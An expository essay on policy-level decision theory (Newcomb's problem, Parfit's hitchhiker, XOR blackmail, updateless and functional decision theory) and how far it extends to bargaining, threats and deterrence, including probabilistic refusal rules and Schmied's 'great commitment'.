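# Commitment and policy-level reasoning in negotiation and deterrence

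## The puzzles and the idea of choosing a policy

In the theory of bargaining and conflict, a commitment is a step someone takes that fixes or limits their own later choices. A union leader makes one when she publicly promises her members that she will not settle for less than a 5% raise. A government makes one when it stations soldiers where an invader would have to shoot at them. Commitments matter because people act on what they expect of each other. A threat or promise influences the other side only if it is credible, meaning that the other side has reason to expect whoever made it to carry it out. But when the time comes, carrying it out usually harms whoever made it and no longer benefits them.

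Decision theory is the study of how an agent (a person, a firm, a state, a computer program) should choose, given what it wants and what it believes. An agent can reason about a choice in two ways. In act-level reasoning, it takes everything it has observed as given and chooses the best act now. In policy-level reasoning, it considers the choice from the standpoint it had before making those observations and looks for the best policy, which is a rule for what to do given each thing it might observe. It then follows that policy, even where another act would now lead to a better outcome.

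An agent that reliably reasons about policies seems to get the benefits of commitment without having to sign or build anything. This works well in a small family of thought experiments, but it is much less clear whether it works in a wage dispute or a nuclear standoff. People who agree about every one of the thought experiments can still disagree about these real cases. Much of the disagreement comes from how the thought experiments work, including their stipulations.

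### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best known of them, Newcomb's problem, in 1969. An agent faces two boxes and may take both or only box B. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. Earlier, a predictor (a party that acts on a forecast of what the agent will do, or would do) forecast this choice. She put the million in box B if she expected the agent to take only that box, and otherwise left it empty. She then went away. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017), a paper that proposes a new theory of rational choice, puts her accuracy at 99%.

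It is worth doing the sum for any accuracy p, because the answer turns out to depend on p so little. Suppose first that the agent treats its own choice as evidence about what the predictor forecast. Then the expected winnings are:

- only box B: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,000 + (1 − p) × $1,001,000

Taking only box B has the higher expected payoff when $2,000,000 × p is more than $1,001,000. This means the predictor's accuracy, p, must be above 0.5005, which is barely better than a coin flip. At 99% accuracy, the expected payoff is $990,000 for taking only box B and $11,000 for taking both boxes.

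Now suppose that the agent considers only what its choice can cause. The predictor has gone, so the agent can't change the probability q that box B is full. Taking only box B is then worth q × $1,000,000, and taking both boxes is worth q × $1,000,000 + $1,000. Taking both is therefore better by $1,000, whatever q is.

Both sums are arithmetically correct, but they use different probabilities that the box is full. The philosopher James Joyce, whom Yudkowsky and Soares quote, likewise says that defenders of rival decision theories agree about how to value outcomes but disagree about the standpoint from which to assess an act.

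People who take both boxes know that they tend to leave with $1,000. Their usual defence is that the predictor has set up a game that rewards irrationality, and that we should not learn rationality from such a game. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that such games exist. A predictor could pay only people who always pick the option that comes first in the alphabet, but nobody would start choosing alphabetically because of that. They reply that Newcomb's predictor considers only which boxes the agent will take, not how it decides, and that anyone can take one box. They call a problem fair when the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They admit that they have no formal definition of fairness, so their claim that their theory does at least as well as any rival in every fair problem is somewhat imprecise.

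### Four decision theories

Under causal decision theory, an agent should choose the act with the best effects. Taking box A has no effect on box B, so the causal decision theorist takes both. Under evidential decision theory, an agent should choose the act whose choice would be the best news. Learning that one had taken only box B would be excellent news about its contents, so the evidential decision theorist leaves the $1,000 in box A.

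Updateless decision theory is the view that an agent should follow the policy with the highest expected utility according to its prior, the probabilities it held before the relevant observations. Utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and the puzzles use dollars in its place. Wei Dai proposed the idea in 2009 in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, a post on the internet forum LessWrong. The theory is called "updateless" because the agent does not revise its probabilities after observing something and then choose again using the revised ones.

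Yudkowsky and Soares propose functional decision theory, under which an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function and ask which output would lead to the best outcome. The theory uses functions because something else may be computing the same one. For example, if two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe both add 6288 and 1048, it would be strange to imagine one showing a different answer while the other stays the same, even though no signal passes between them. Yudkowsky and Soares think an agent and a good predictor of that agent are related in roughly this way. So when a functional decision theorist imagines taking both boxes, she also imagines that the predictor foresaw it and left box B empty.

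Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge a gap in this theory. Imagining a function with a different output means imagining a mathematical falsehood, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how to reason from one. Nobody knows, either, how an agent could learn by observation and experiment which things in the world depend on its decision function. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem for their theory. Dai left a similar gap in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, where he assumes that the agent has a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and postpones explaining how it works. The gap matters little in a thought experiment, because whoever writes the puzzle also states what depends on what, but someone facing an actual opponent isn't told.

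### From acts to policies

In Newcomb's problem, the agent sees nothing relevant before it chooses, so choosing a policy is little different from choosing an act. The two differ more in Parfit's hitchhiker, named after the philosopher Derek Parfit. An agent is dying in the desert, and a driver offers a lift to the city if the agent will withdraw $1,000 on arrival and hand it over. The driver cannot enforce the deal, but she detects lies with 99% accuracy and drives on if she thinks the agent will not pay.

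Once in the city, the causal decision theorist sees nothing to gain by paying, and the evidential decision theorist would consider it bad news to learn that she was $1,000 poorer. Neither pays, and because both can foresee this in the desert, neither can honestly promise to pay. Yudkowsky and Soares set the loss from being left to die at $1,000,000. If the driver misjudges 1% of the agents who would pay and 1% of those who would not, the first group loses about $11,000 on average and the second about $990,000.

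Either kind of agent would sign a binding contract in the desert if the driver had one, but the policy-level agent behaves as though it had signed even without a contract. *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, a forum post, describes this as something like cooperating with one's past self, which is helpful for readers who find the talk of functions too strange.

A small table can show how the two ways of reasoning differ. In it, x is what the agent has observed, a is an act, π is a policy, π(x) is the act that the policy assigns to x, and U is utility. E[U ∣ …] is the expected utility given what is to the right of the bar.

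| | Evidential version | Causal version |
|---|---|---|
| Act-level: having observed x, do the act a with the highest | E[U ∣ a, x] | E[U ∣ do(a), x] |
| Policy-level: do π(x), where π is the policy with the highest | E[U ∣ π] | E[U ∣ do(π)] |

The "do" notation comes from the computer scientist Judea Pearl. It means that one imagines setting the act (or the policy) from outside and updates only one's beliefs about its effects, whereas ordinary conditioning would also update one's beliefs about its causes.

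The observation x appears to the right of the bar in the upper row but not in the lower one. The policy-level agent uses x only after choosing a policy, to look up the act that the policy assigns to it. For the hitchhiker, x is "I am in the city". Conditioning on x removes the cases in which the driver leaves the agent in the desert, so the only difference left is the $1,000 that the agent pays or keeps. Without that conditioning, the sum still includes those cases, and they far outweigh the $1,000.

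These formulas follow *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli, 2023), which compares the theories in a common notation. The paper also points out that the difference from act-level reasoning comes mainly from not conditioning on x. An agent that compared whole policies but still conditioned on x would behave almost exactly like an act-level agent, because only the part of the policy that deals with x would affect the comparison.

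On their reading, functional decision theory belongs in the lower row too, but it uses a broader notion of cause. Under this notion, changing one's decision function also changes every other copy of it. This makes a difference in a prisoner's dilemma between an agent and her psychological twin. The twins choose separately whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets $1,000,000 if both cooperate and $1,000 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $1,001,000 and the cooperator gets nothing. Neither observes anything beforehand, so leaving out x changes nothing. A causal decision theorist who chooses whole policies still defects, since her policy has no physical effect on her twin. A functional decision theorist cooperates. Ranking policies by the prior is therefore separate from treating similar reasoners' choices as changing together, and somebody could accept either idea without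 the other. The second idea becomes important when the other party is also a decision theorist.

Updateless decision theory itself needed one repair. In Dai's first version, the agent used its prior to score each possible response to the observation it had actually received, but responses chosen one at a time don't always add up to a good policy. LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, a reference page on the forum, gives an example. Someone flips a coin, shows it to the agent, and offers a choice of $10 or $20. The experimenter also simulates what the agent would have answered had the coin landed the other way, and pays nothing if the two answers differ. An agent that starts out expecting its counterpart to answer "$10" will answer "$10" as well, and so will the counterpart. In the repaired version, described in McAllister's *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory* (2011), the agent scores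 every complete mapping from inputs to outputs before any input arrives, keeps the best one, and afterwards only looks up the answer. It therefore answers "$20" whichever way the coin lands. The repair matters because the eventual hope is for such an agent to coordinate with strangers as well as with itself.

A serious objection remains, and it is clearest in a transparent version of Newcomb's problem, where the agent can see into box B as well. The predictor has put the million there if she forecast that the agent would leave box A behind on seeing box B full. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz argues that the rational choice for an agent who sees the million is to take both boxes, since this yields $1,000 more for certain. He grants that almost all of the people who take one box end up with a million, while most of those who take both get $1,000, but he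 doesn't think this settles which choice is rational. MacDermott and colleagues calculate that if the predictor is 99% accurate, agents who would take both boxes average $11,000, while agents who would leave the thousand when they see the million average $990,010.

The dispute is over whether the best plan to adopt in advance must also be one that an agent can rationally carry out at every step. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, calls this principle dynamic consistency: a plan is rationally choosable if and only if it is rationally implementable. In the hitchhiker case, everyone agrees that "accept the lift and then pay" is choosable, but an act-level agent cannot rationally implement it. Policy-level theorists respond by revising their view of what is rational once the agent reaches the city. The alternative is to accept that rational agents sometimes cannot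 carry out the plan they would most like to have, and to look for a binding contract. Yudkowsky and Soares observe that paying the driver and leaving the thousand have exactly the same structure, although many people's intuitions favour paying the driver and taking both boxes. They conclude that such intuitions deserve little trust. That seems fair, but the same distrust applies to the intuition that one should pay the driver. Critics have also looked for cases where intuition opposes the policy more strongly, including one in which the agent must take a box that visibly contains a bomb.

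The transparent version also needs careful wording to avoid a contradiction. Suppose the predictor fills box B if and only if she expects the agent to take one box, and the rule doesn't specify what the agent sees. An agent could then adopt the policy "take one box only if the million is missing", and every forecast about it would be wrong, which contradicts the predictor's 99% record. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by making the forecast depend on the agent's policy, for instance on what it would do if it saw a full box. So the puzzle works only if the predictor forecasts a policy. Most people in a negotiation try to forecast what the other side will do, and it is not obvious how often they also forecast its policy.

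### XOR blackmail

So far the evidential decision theorist has done well in Newcomb's problem and badly in the desert. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015), Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein devised a puzzle that shows a different weakness. Their version involves a wealthy stock-trading program, a looming scandal and a payment of $100 million to a researcher known for honesty, and Yudkowsky and Soares retell it with termites.

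An agent has heard a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000, but she does not know whether it is true. A greedy but scrupulously honest predictor finds out whether it is and forecasts how she would respond to a certain letter. The predictor sends the letter only if there are no termites and she will pay the predictor $1,000 on reading it, or there are termites and she will not pay. The letter explains all this. The puzzle is called XOR blackmail because XOR, or "exclusive or", means that exactly one of two things is true, in this case that the house has termites or that the agent will pay. For simplicity, assume the predictor never errs. If the agent receives the letter, should she pay?

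To compare policies one needs a starting probability of termites. Let it be 1%.

| Policy on receiving the letter | No termites (99%) | Termites (1%) | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | The letter comes and she pays $1,000 | No letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 | $10,990 |
| Refuse | No letter comes and she loses nothing | The letter comes and she loses $1,000,000 | $10,000 |

The agent whose policy is to pay loses $1,000 in 99 cases out of 100, and has termites exactly as often as the agent who refuses. She is therefore worse off by 99% of $1,000, or $990, on average. If the probability of termites is t, the average difference is (1 − t) × $1,000, so refusing is better unless the agent is certain that the rumour is true.

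The evidential decision theorist still pays, because she conditions on having received the letter. Given the letter, if she pays, there are no termites and she loses $1,000; if she refuses, there are termites and she loses $1,000,000. Paying is therefore much better news. Both conditionals are true, but the comparison leaves out that her policy determines when the letter comes. Because she is disposed to pay, she gets the letter whenever her house has no termites, and then pays $1,000 to learn that it has none. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that any competent predictor who understands her can reliably take her money.

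Defenders of evidential theory answer older counterexamples mostly by pointing out that an agent who knows her own inclinations well enough learns nothing further from her act. That does not help here, because she pays even with perfect self-knowledge, and even when she is already confident that she will pay.

The causal decision theorist refuses to pay, since paying does nothing about termites. The functional decision theorist also refuses, but for a different reason. The causal decision theorist thinks that if she had paid, she would have had the same letter, the same termites and $1,000 less, which assumes that an infallible predictor made a mistake. The functional decision theorist thinks that if she had paid, the letter would never have come. An updateless agent, going by the averages in the table, also refuses. So the two policy-level theories do well in the box, desert and letter puzzles,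 while causal and evidential theory each fail in at least one, at least if we measure failure in dollars.

XOR blackmail involves no threat, despite its name. A threat is a declared intention to harm the other side unless it complies, and carrying it out would also leave the threatener worse off. The letter writer cannot cause the termite infestation. The puzzle is good evidence that it is hard to extract money from a policy-level agent by selectively delivering news, but much weaker evidence about how such an agent would fare against someone who could harm it.

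### Three situations with two sides

Negotiation and deterrence involve other parties who want things and can change how they try to get them, unlike Newcomb's predictor, who wants nothing from the agent, and the termite predictor, who always follows the rule in her letter. Three simple situations can represent many cases of both negotiation and deterrence.

In Chicken, two drivers speed towards each other on a narrow road. Each would most like to drive straight while the other swerves. If both swerve, neither loses much. Swerving alone is humiliating, and a collision is the worst outcome for both. Each driver would do well if the other were convinced that she would not swerve, and each knows that the same is true of the other.

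In the ultimatum game, a proposer makes a single offer to divide a sum, say $100, between herself and a responder. They split the money that way if he accepts, and both get nothing if he refuses. The disagreement point, which is what each side gets when bargaining fails, is therefore zero for both. A responder who considers only the $5 he has been offered is choosing between $5 and nothing. He may see the choice differently if he considers what offers people like him tend to receive, and the proposer may too if she considers what kind of responders she creates.

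In a LessWrong example of a deterrent threat, Alice announces that she will hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her. Bob then steals something small. Going after him would now leave Alice worse off than letting it go, so act-level reasoning favours letting it go. But if Bob had been sure that she would come after him, he might not have stolen from her. Whether a policy of following through is better than a policy of letting it go depends on how often Bob steals from people who follow through, which Alice isn't told.

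### What the puzzles stipulate

The puzzles do hand the agent such numbers, along with a good deal else. *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?*, a forum post that defends functional decision theory, is unusually open about this. Its standard setting has a predictor who can simulate the agent perfectly and who responds to its actions without seeing which decision theory it uses, and an agent who knows the whole set-up in advance and has a well-calibrated prior over the situations it might be in. Set beside the two drivers, the $100 and Bob, the puzzles rest on five stipulations that real disputes do not supply:

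- There is a known predictor. The agent knows that someone has forecast its choice, roughly how accurately, and that the forecast depends on its policy. Bob may have formed a vague impression of Alice from gossip, or may not have thought about her at all.
- The payoffs are known. A lift is worth $1,000,000 and costs $1,000, and nobody argues about it. Bargainers often don't know what a deal is worth to the other side, and they have good reasons to misstate what it is worth to themselves.
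- The agent has a complete list of what it might observe: a letter or no letter, a full box or an empty one. It needs the list because a policy assigns an act to every item on it. Disputes regularly turn on an offer or an incident that neither side had thought of beforehand.
- Everyone accepts the same prior. In XOR blackmail the 1% hardly matters, since refusing wins at nearly any figure, but Alice's case depends entirely on such a figure, and she and Bob may start from different ones. It is also unclear how far back the starting point should lie, which is the issue in counterfactual mugging, a puzzle about paying up after a lost coin toss.
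- No second party is choosing a policy of its own. The predictor's rule is part of the puzzle, and she never asks whether another rule would bring her more. The other driver in Chicken does ask, and may be working out which policy to adopt at the same moment and by the same method.

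## The view that policy reasoning extends to threats and bargaining

Yudkowsky, Soares and others who share their approach can accept that real disputes lack these stipulations. They think this makes such disputes harder to calculate but doesn't change the kind of problem. A bargainer deciding what to demand already forecasts how the other side would respond and acts on the forecast, as Newcomb's predictor does. It is therefore worth choosing carefully how one would respond, and people who consider only the offer in front of them choose badly.

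*Ultimatum Game*, a reference page on Yudkowsky's approach, works through a version of the game with $10. An offer of $1 resembles the transparent version of Newcomb's problem, because the proposer has already predicted the responder's behavior and fixed the sum by the time he sees it. Causal and evidential decision theorists both take the dollar, since refusing can no longer raise the offer or provide evidence that it is higher. A proposer who knows this offers $1. A policy-level responder instead considers which offers his pattern of acceptances and refusals would attract. An act-level proposer who can simulate him finds that he would refuse anything below $9, so she offers $9.

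The same page applies the game to the sale of a used car. The car is worth $5,000 to the only seller in town and $8,000 to the only buyer, so a sale creates a gain of $3,000 to divide. If the buyer credibly refuses to pay more than $5,300, the seller faces the same choice as a responder offered $1 out of $10. Wage talks fit the game even better, because a union can shut the company down and there are no competing offers to show what the work would earn elsewhere.

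### A predictor with something to lose

The argument about threats starts from the bomb puzzle, which critics use against functional decision theory. An agent must take either a right-hand box, which is safe but costs $100, or a left-hand box, which is free. A predictor has put a bomb in the left-hand box if she forecast that the agent would take the right-hand one, and she errs once in a trillion trillion cases. A truthful note tells the agent that she forecast the right-hand box and that the bomb is in the left-hand one. Functional decision theory still recommends the left-hand box, because agents with that policy save $100 and almost never find a bomb. Critics object that an agent who follows this recommendation after reading the note dies to save $100.

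Defenders of the policy recast the puzzle as a ransomware attack:

1. A criminal group can encrypt a company's data and demand $100 for the key. Before attacking, it forecasts how the company would respond.
2. If the group expects payment, it attacks and leaves a ransom note. The company pays and recovers its data.
3. If the group expects a refusal, it leaves the company alone. Attacking would waste its work and attract the police and bad publicity, and it would earn nothing.
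4. A company whose policy is to pay therefore loses $100 whenever such a group finds it. A company whose policy is to refuse hardly ever sees a note.
5. Very occasionally, the group misjudges a company that refuses. That company now has encrypted data and could recover it for $100. It refuses and takes the much larger loss.

This story adds to the bomb puzzle only that the group loses something when a victim refuses. That loss gives the group a reason to follow the rule that the puzzle simply stipulates.

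Newcomb's predictor forecasts what the agent will in fact do, whereas the ransomware group forecasts what a company would do if it found a note, and leaves no note if it expects a refusal. Defenders conclude that a predictor of the second kind is in effect another player in a game, since one can always describe what she does after her forecast as her best response to the agent's policy, given suitable payoffs. A proposer who thinks "if I get greedy, he'll refuse" is also responding to a forecast of the other player's policy. Strategies in games often lose in one situation in order to gain in others, so on this view a company that has the bad luck to receive a ransom note and refuses to pay is no stranger than a responder who turns down $1.

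The comparison with extortion makes the bomb puzzle look more ordinary. But although one can invent payoffs that would make any fixed rule worth following, a group with actual payoffs can choose among rules. It might decide to attack a few companies that refuse so that the others start to worry. If the predictor is also treated as a player, she may be choosing a policy too.

The size of the stakes also matters more here than in Newcomb's problem. Suppose the ransom is r and refusing it would cost the company L. Refusing is the better policy only if attackers hit companies that refuse less than r/L times as often as companies that pay. With a ransom of $100, that means less than a tenth as often if the loss is $1,000, and less than a thousandth as often if the loss is $100,000. Newcomb's predictor needs hardly any accuracy, because the prize is a thousand times what the agent gives up. In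 extortion, the victim usually saves less than it risks, so refusing is better only if the attacker is good at telling which victims would refuse. Whether real attackers can do this, and how many attack regardless, are empirical questions.

### Refusing some of the time

Flat refusal has a further drawback in bargaining, where the other side may sincerely disagree about what is fair. If the responder insists on $5 and the proposer thinks $4.99 is right, both get nothing. But if the responder accepts any offer, a proposer who can predict this will offer very little.

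*Cooperating with agents with different ideas of fairness, while resisting exploitation* (Yudkowsky, 2013) looks for something in between. It imagines two agents who can read each other's source code and play four rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. In each round, both get 3 if they cooperate and 2 if they defect. If only one defects, it gets 5 and the other gets 0. Each agent therefore totals 12 if both always cooperate and 8 if both always defect. Suppose one agent proposes to defect in a single round while the other cooperates in all four, for totals of 14 and 9. The other seems to have reason to agree, since 9 is more than 8, but if its code shows that it would agree, it will never be offered 12.

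Yudkowsky's principle is to accept less than one's fair share only if the other side also gets less than it would have got from the fair deal. Suppose an even deal would give two agents 12 each, but the first sincerely thinks that 13 for itself and 11 for its partner would be fair. The partner can agree to a deal that gives the first agent 11 and itself 10. Both do better than 8, and the first agent gains nothing from its view of fairness, because it would have got 12 from the even deal. Yudkowsky assumed that each agent has some "magical" way of working out what is fair, but people disagree about that.

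In the ultimatum game, the responder can get the same effect by leaving his answer partly to chance. Suppose he thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer wants to keep d dollars, where d is more than 5. If he accepts with probability p, she can expect p × d on average. She does worse than she would have done with the fair offer if p × d is less than 5, so he should accept with a probability just under 5/d. If she demands $6, that is just under 5/6, or 83.3%. Rounding down to whole percentages gives:

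| Proposer would keep | Responder accepts | Proposer's average | Responder's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 | 100% | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| $6 | 83% | $4.98 | $3.32 |
| $7 | 71% | $4.97 | $2.13 |
| $8 | 62% | $4.96 | $1.24 |
| $9 | 55% | $4.95 | $0.55 |

The proposer can't get more than $5 on average, whatever she demands, but some deals fail. When she demands $6, she and the responder lose the whole $10 in 17% of cases, or $1.70 on average. Compared with certain acceptance, she loses $1.02 and he loses $0.68. Once she has offered him $4, he would always expect more from accepting, so an act-level responder won't follow the rule unless something binds him to it.

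Yudkowsky accepted some waste on purpose. According to *Ultimatum Game*, the researcher Stuart Armstrong had already proved that a bargaining method cannot both avoid all waste and give nobody a reason to lie about what they want. Replying to Yudkowsky in 2013, Armstrong suggested a less wasteful method, in which each side gets what the other thinks is its fair share. If the responder thinks $5 each is fair and the proposer thinks she deserves $6, he gets $4 and she gets $5, so $1 is wasted. One commenter objected that a person's claim would then affect only the other side's payoff, so anyone with a little spite could hurt the other side, or threaten to, without losing anything, whereas an inflated claim under Yudkowsky's rule always costs the claimant something.

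*Cooperative Oracles* turned Yudkowsky's idea into a formal model in 2017. Each player has a "fair set", the outcomes in which it does not feel exploited. The model takes the players' ideas of fairness as inputs rather than deriving them.

Proposers need a policy too. If a responder will accept only $9, *Ultimatum Game* suggests that the proposer could offer $9 half the time and $1 otherwise. The responder then averages $4.50, less than if he had asked for $5. The page similarly recommends offering $9 with a probability of at most 55% to a robot whose code rejects anything lower. If people gave such robots what they demanded, an opponent who could rewrite himself would become one. But if a field yields an "unfair" amount of grain, one should take it, because nobody designed the field to extract a better deal. Anyone following the rule therefore has to judge whether an obstacle exists because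 someone expected it to improve their terms.

The right probability also depends on how other responders behave. Suppose a responder accepts offers of $3 with 70% probability, which gives proposers $4.90 on average. If more than one responder in 14 accepts such offers 90% of the time instead, a proposer who cannot tell the two kinds apart averages more than $5 and should offer everyone $3. The firmer responders would then have to refuse more often to make up for the softer ones.

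Laboratory subjects refuse offers more often than the rule requires. The page reports that they accepted $5 in 96% of cases, $4 in 79%, $3 in 45%, $2 in 27% and $1 in 20%. At those rates, a proposer could expect $4.80 on average from an even split, $4.74 from offering $4, and only $3.15 from offering $3. Most proposers seem to anticipate this, since 85% of them offer at least $4. Responders are also much more willing to take $2 when they know that the experimenter has barred the proposer from offering more. According to the page, this is a sign that people behave like algorithms that know other algorithms are reasoning about them, although the subjects can't read each other's code. The figures are good evidence that low offers earn proposers less, but weaker evidence of policy-level reasoning, because resentment of a proposer who could have offered more would produce the same pattern.

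In *Probabilistic Negotiation*, an employee describes trying the rule on his employer. Before his annual review, he told his boss that he would certainly stay if he got the top rating, but that the probability would fall to 90% after an average rating, 70% after a below-average one and 50% if he was put on a performance improvement plan. He got an average rating, rolled a 6 on a ten-sided die, and stayed. His boss took the announcement well, which the employee attributes to the boss's experience running a risk analytics team at a financial technology company.

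There is no way to tell whether the announcement affected his rating. The boss didn't see him roll the die, and an employee who had never meant to leave could have told the same story. He had offered to generate the number in a way the company could check, but the company didn't think it necessary.

Commenters on his post raised two objections. The first was that a fixed threshold gives a calculating opponent the same incentive as randomising does, and gives an optimistic one no reason to gamble on a low offer. The second was that if the boss had settled on a rating before hearing the announcement, the boss would have committed first and kept the advantage, which is how commitment races begin. The first objection is correct about deterrence. Randomising helps only when a proposer makes a low offer anyway, for instance because she sincerely believes she deserves $6. The responder then gets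 $3.32 on average, whereas he would get nothing if he always refused such offers.

### Giving in to threats with a low enough probability

The rule extends to threats with little change. Let g be what the threatener gains if the victim gives in, and c what it costs the threatener to carry out the threat if the victim does not. If the victim gives in with probability p, the threat is worth p × g − (1 − p) × c to the threatener. Making no threat is worth zero. So the threat is a losing proposition if

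p < c / (g + c)

Suppose the threatener demands $1,000 and carrying out the threat would cost $500. The limit is then 500/(1,000 + 500), or one third. If the victim gives in 30% of the time, the threatener collects an average of $300 and spends an average of $350, for a loss of $50.

The policy costs the victim much more than that if a threat does arrive. If the threatener can do $3,000 worth of damage, always paying would cost the victim $1,000, always refusing would cost $3,000, and giving in 30% of the time would cost $2,400 on average. The policy is therefore worth having only if it prevents enough threats. Its advantage over always refusing is that it saves the victim an average of $600 when a threat comes anyway.

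To use the formula, the victim needs to know g and c, but both are the threatener's private information. If carrying out the threat really costs only $100, the limit is 1/11, and the threatener makes an average profit of $230 from a victim who gives in 30% of the time. The threatener has conflicting reasons to mislead. A threat is more credible if it looks cheap to carry out, but a victim who follows the formula gives in more often if it looks expensive. Defenders of the rule say that a victim who knows nothing about these figures should not give in at all, and that one who knows a little should choose a probability low enough to be safe.

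The limit approaches zero as c does. If c is negative, the other side would gain from acting anyway. For example, a landlord may evict a tenant for not paying and let the flat to someone who will. No policy of refusal can deter him, and defenders of the rule do not count his warning as a threat.

In Chicken, the rule can require a driver to refuse to swerve only rarely. Say that driving straight while the other driver swerves is worth 1, swerving alone is worth −1, and a collision is worth −99 to each driver. A fair coin toss to decide who swerves would be worth 0 to each on average. If one driver instead commits to driving straight, the other can swerve with any probability below 99% and leave her worse off than the coin toss would have. The worse a collision would be for her, the more often he can swerve. This looks better suited to a nuclear standoff than always refusing does, but he still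 has to accept more than a 1% chance of a collision, in which he would also lose 99.

The party that wants to deter can do a similar calculation. Suppose that Bob would gain $50 by stealing from Alice and would lose $500 if she came after him. She makes theft unprofitable by following through more than 10% of the time, as long as Bob knows this. Policy-level reasoning therefore supports making some threats as well as resisting them. *Isn't it a threat to reject unfair offers in the Ultimatum Game?*, a forum post from July 2026, points to the resulting tension. A responder who vows to refuse less than $5 appears to be making a threat himself, so the view needs some account of which demands should be resisted.

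In Astral Codex Ten's *Game Theory Of Michigan Muslims*, the writer Scott Alexander considered how voters who wanted Kamala Harris to change her position on Palestine could use a probabilistic rule to bargain with her. If her platform gave them twice as much of what they wanted as Donald Trump's did, they could vote for her with a probability of two thirds, and promise to raise it to certainty if she changed her position. Alexander liked this idea, but then argued that threatening to vote for Trump with a probability of one third is weaker than threatening to do so for certain, and amounts to a firm threat from a bloc a third of the size.

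His objection shows that the voters' rule left out what Harris stood to gain or lose. In Yudkowsky's rule, the chance of refusal depends on the other side's stakes, but these voters set theirs by how satisfied they were. Suppose a bloc of 90,000 voters would move the margin by 180,000 if they all switched sides, and conceding to them would reduce Harris's margin among everyone else by 80,000. If each voter switches with a probability of one third, she can expect to lose 60,000 by standing firm, which is better than conceding. If the probability is one half, she can expect to lose 90,000, and conceding becomes worthwhile.

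### Committing in advance to everything at once

These policies work only if the agent will follow them even when doing so leaves it worse off, and nobody can draw up a separate commitment for every dispute that might arise. Elias Schmied proposes a way around this in *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as “commitment theory”* (2026). He starts from a point both sides accept. Even Schwarz, who rejects functional decision theory, calls it uncontroversial that an agent who can commit herself in advance to taking one box should do so. He means that she binds herself, turning her future self into an automaton that carries out the plan without making a fresh decision.

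Schmied's example is a near-perfect predictor who threatens to publish something embarrassing unless the agent pays $100. Making the threat leaves the predictor slightly worse off, and he makes it only if he expects her to pay. Everyone agrees that she should bind herself beforehand not to pay, if she can. Since there are many situations like this and she can't foresee them all, Schmied argues that she should commit now to doing whatever it would have been good to have committed to. He calls this the great commitment, and thinks it is good by definition. Someone who has made it will behave like a functional decision theorist without having to believe that refusing to pay, or taking the box with the bomb, is the rational act. He leaves the question of exactly what the commitment covers to further research.

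Other decision theorists were not sure that this settles much. The philosopher Kenny Easwaran, commenting on Schmied's post, distinguished between asking which act is rational and asking which decision algorithm is. He thinks Newcomb problems show that the best algorithm does not always produce the rational act. Dai, who proposed updateless decision theory, was reluctant to give up the word "rational". He added that he had little idea what concrete recommendations LessWrong's kind of decision theory makes.

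Yudkowsky objected that a causal decision theorist who makes the great commitment does not become a functional decision theorist. She values a commitment only for what it can cause, so she has no reason to make one about predictions that others have already made. He said that such an agent "loses all precommitment races". Schmied replied that this hardly matters for people, because nobody has been predicting them closely enough to tell whether they would make the great commitment or adopt functional decision theory.

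The argument depends on the phrase "would have been good". Its meaning is clear in Schmied's example because the predictor's rule is fixed, so a policy of paying costs $100 and a policy of refusing costs nothing. The meaning is less clear in the ransomware case without the stipulations. There, which commitment would have been good depends on how much less often attackers hit companies that refuse. Two sensible companies with different estimates could reach opposite conclusions, although a fact about the attackers would show which company was right.

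In the ultimatum game, there may be no fact about which commitment would have been good. A reader commenting on *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* asked whether he had just committed himself to always demanding $9 of the $10, since it would be good to have done so. It would be good if the proposer gives in to any firm demand. If she has already committed to keeping $5, demanding $9 gets him nothing, and it would have been good to demand $5. If she has also made the great commitment, to do whatever it would have been good to commit to, then what would have been good for each depends on what the other is committed to. In whole dollars, there are nine ways to divide the money so that both get something, and in each of them, each side's demand is the best possible given the other's. "Would have been good" describes all nine equally well, so it doesn't determine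 what either side should demand.

*Ultimatum Game* acknowledges that if both players try to do what they would have precommitted to do, the situation seems to turn into "precommitment warfare", and that nobody has derived a formal solution from scratch. Yudkowsky's probabilistic rule avoids the problem by starting from a division that the responder already considers fair.

Another commenter asked Schmied whether the difficulties he acknowledged in his framing came from ongoing, ill-defined situations, such as political negotiation or military aggression between nuclear powers. Schmied answered that complexity was not the issue. That seems right, since a complicated problem can have a best policy that is hard to find. Even in the ultimatum game, which is about as simple as a negotiation can be, "would have been good" doesn't determine an answer, because a second person is also choosing.

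The vagueness of the great commitment also affects how well it deters. When a reader worried about locking in bad commitments, Schmied said that he had kept it vague on purpose. If it turned out to require something crazy, "you can just decide that you didn't mean anything like that". The vagueness protects the agent, but it also helps an extortionist, who may expect a victim looking at encrypted data to decide that refusing is crazy. Another reader said that he would give up a few hundred dollars, or even more, to honour what his past self would have wanted, but that he would not burn to death for it. Most people probably have a similar limit, and an extortionist who can guess it only has to threaten something worse.

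## The view that a commitment must be made, not reasoned into

An older tradition in bargaining theory holds that Schmied's great commitment, which anyone can make silently and in a moment, is too easy to be a commitment. In this tradition, committing is a move in the game, like making an offer or moving troops. Signing a contract, hiring a delegate or building a machine counts because it changes one's later options or payoffs. People who have made no such move remain free to do whatever is best at the time, and others will expect them to do it.

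### Ways of binding oneself

The classic statement of this view is *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), by the economist Thomas Schelling. Schelling pointed out that a bargainer often gains by having fewer options, as long as the other side knows it, even though one would expect more options to make her stronger.

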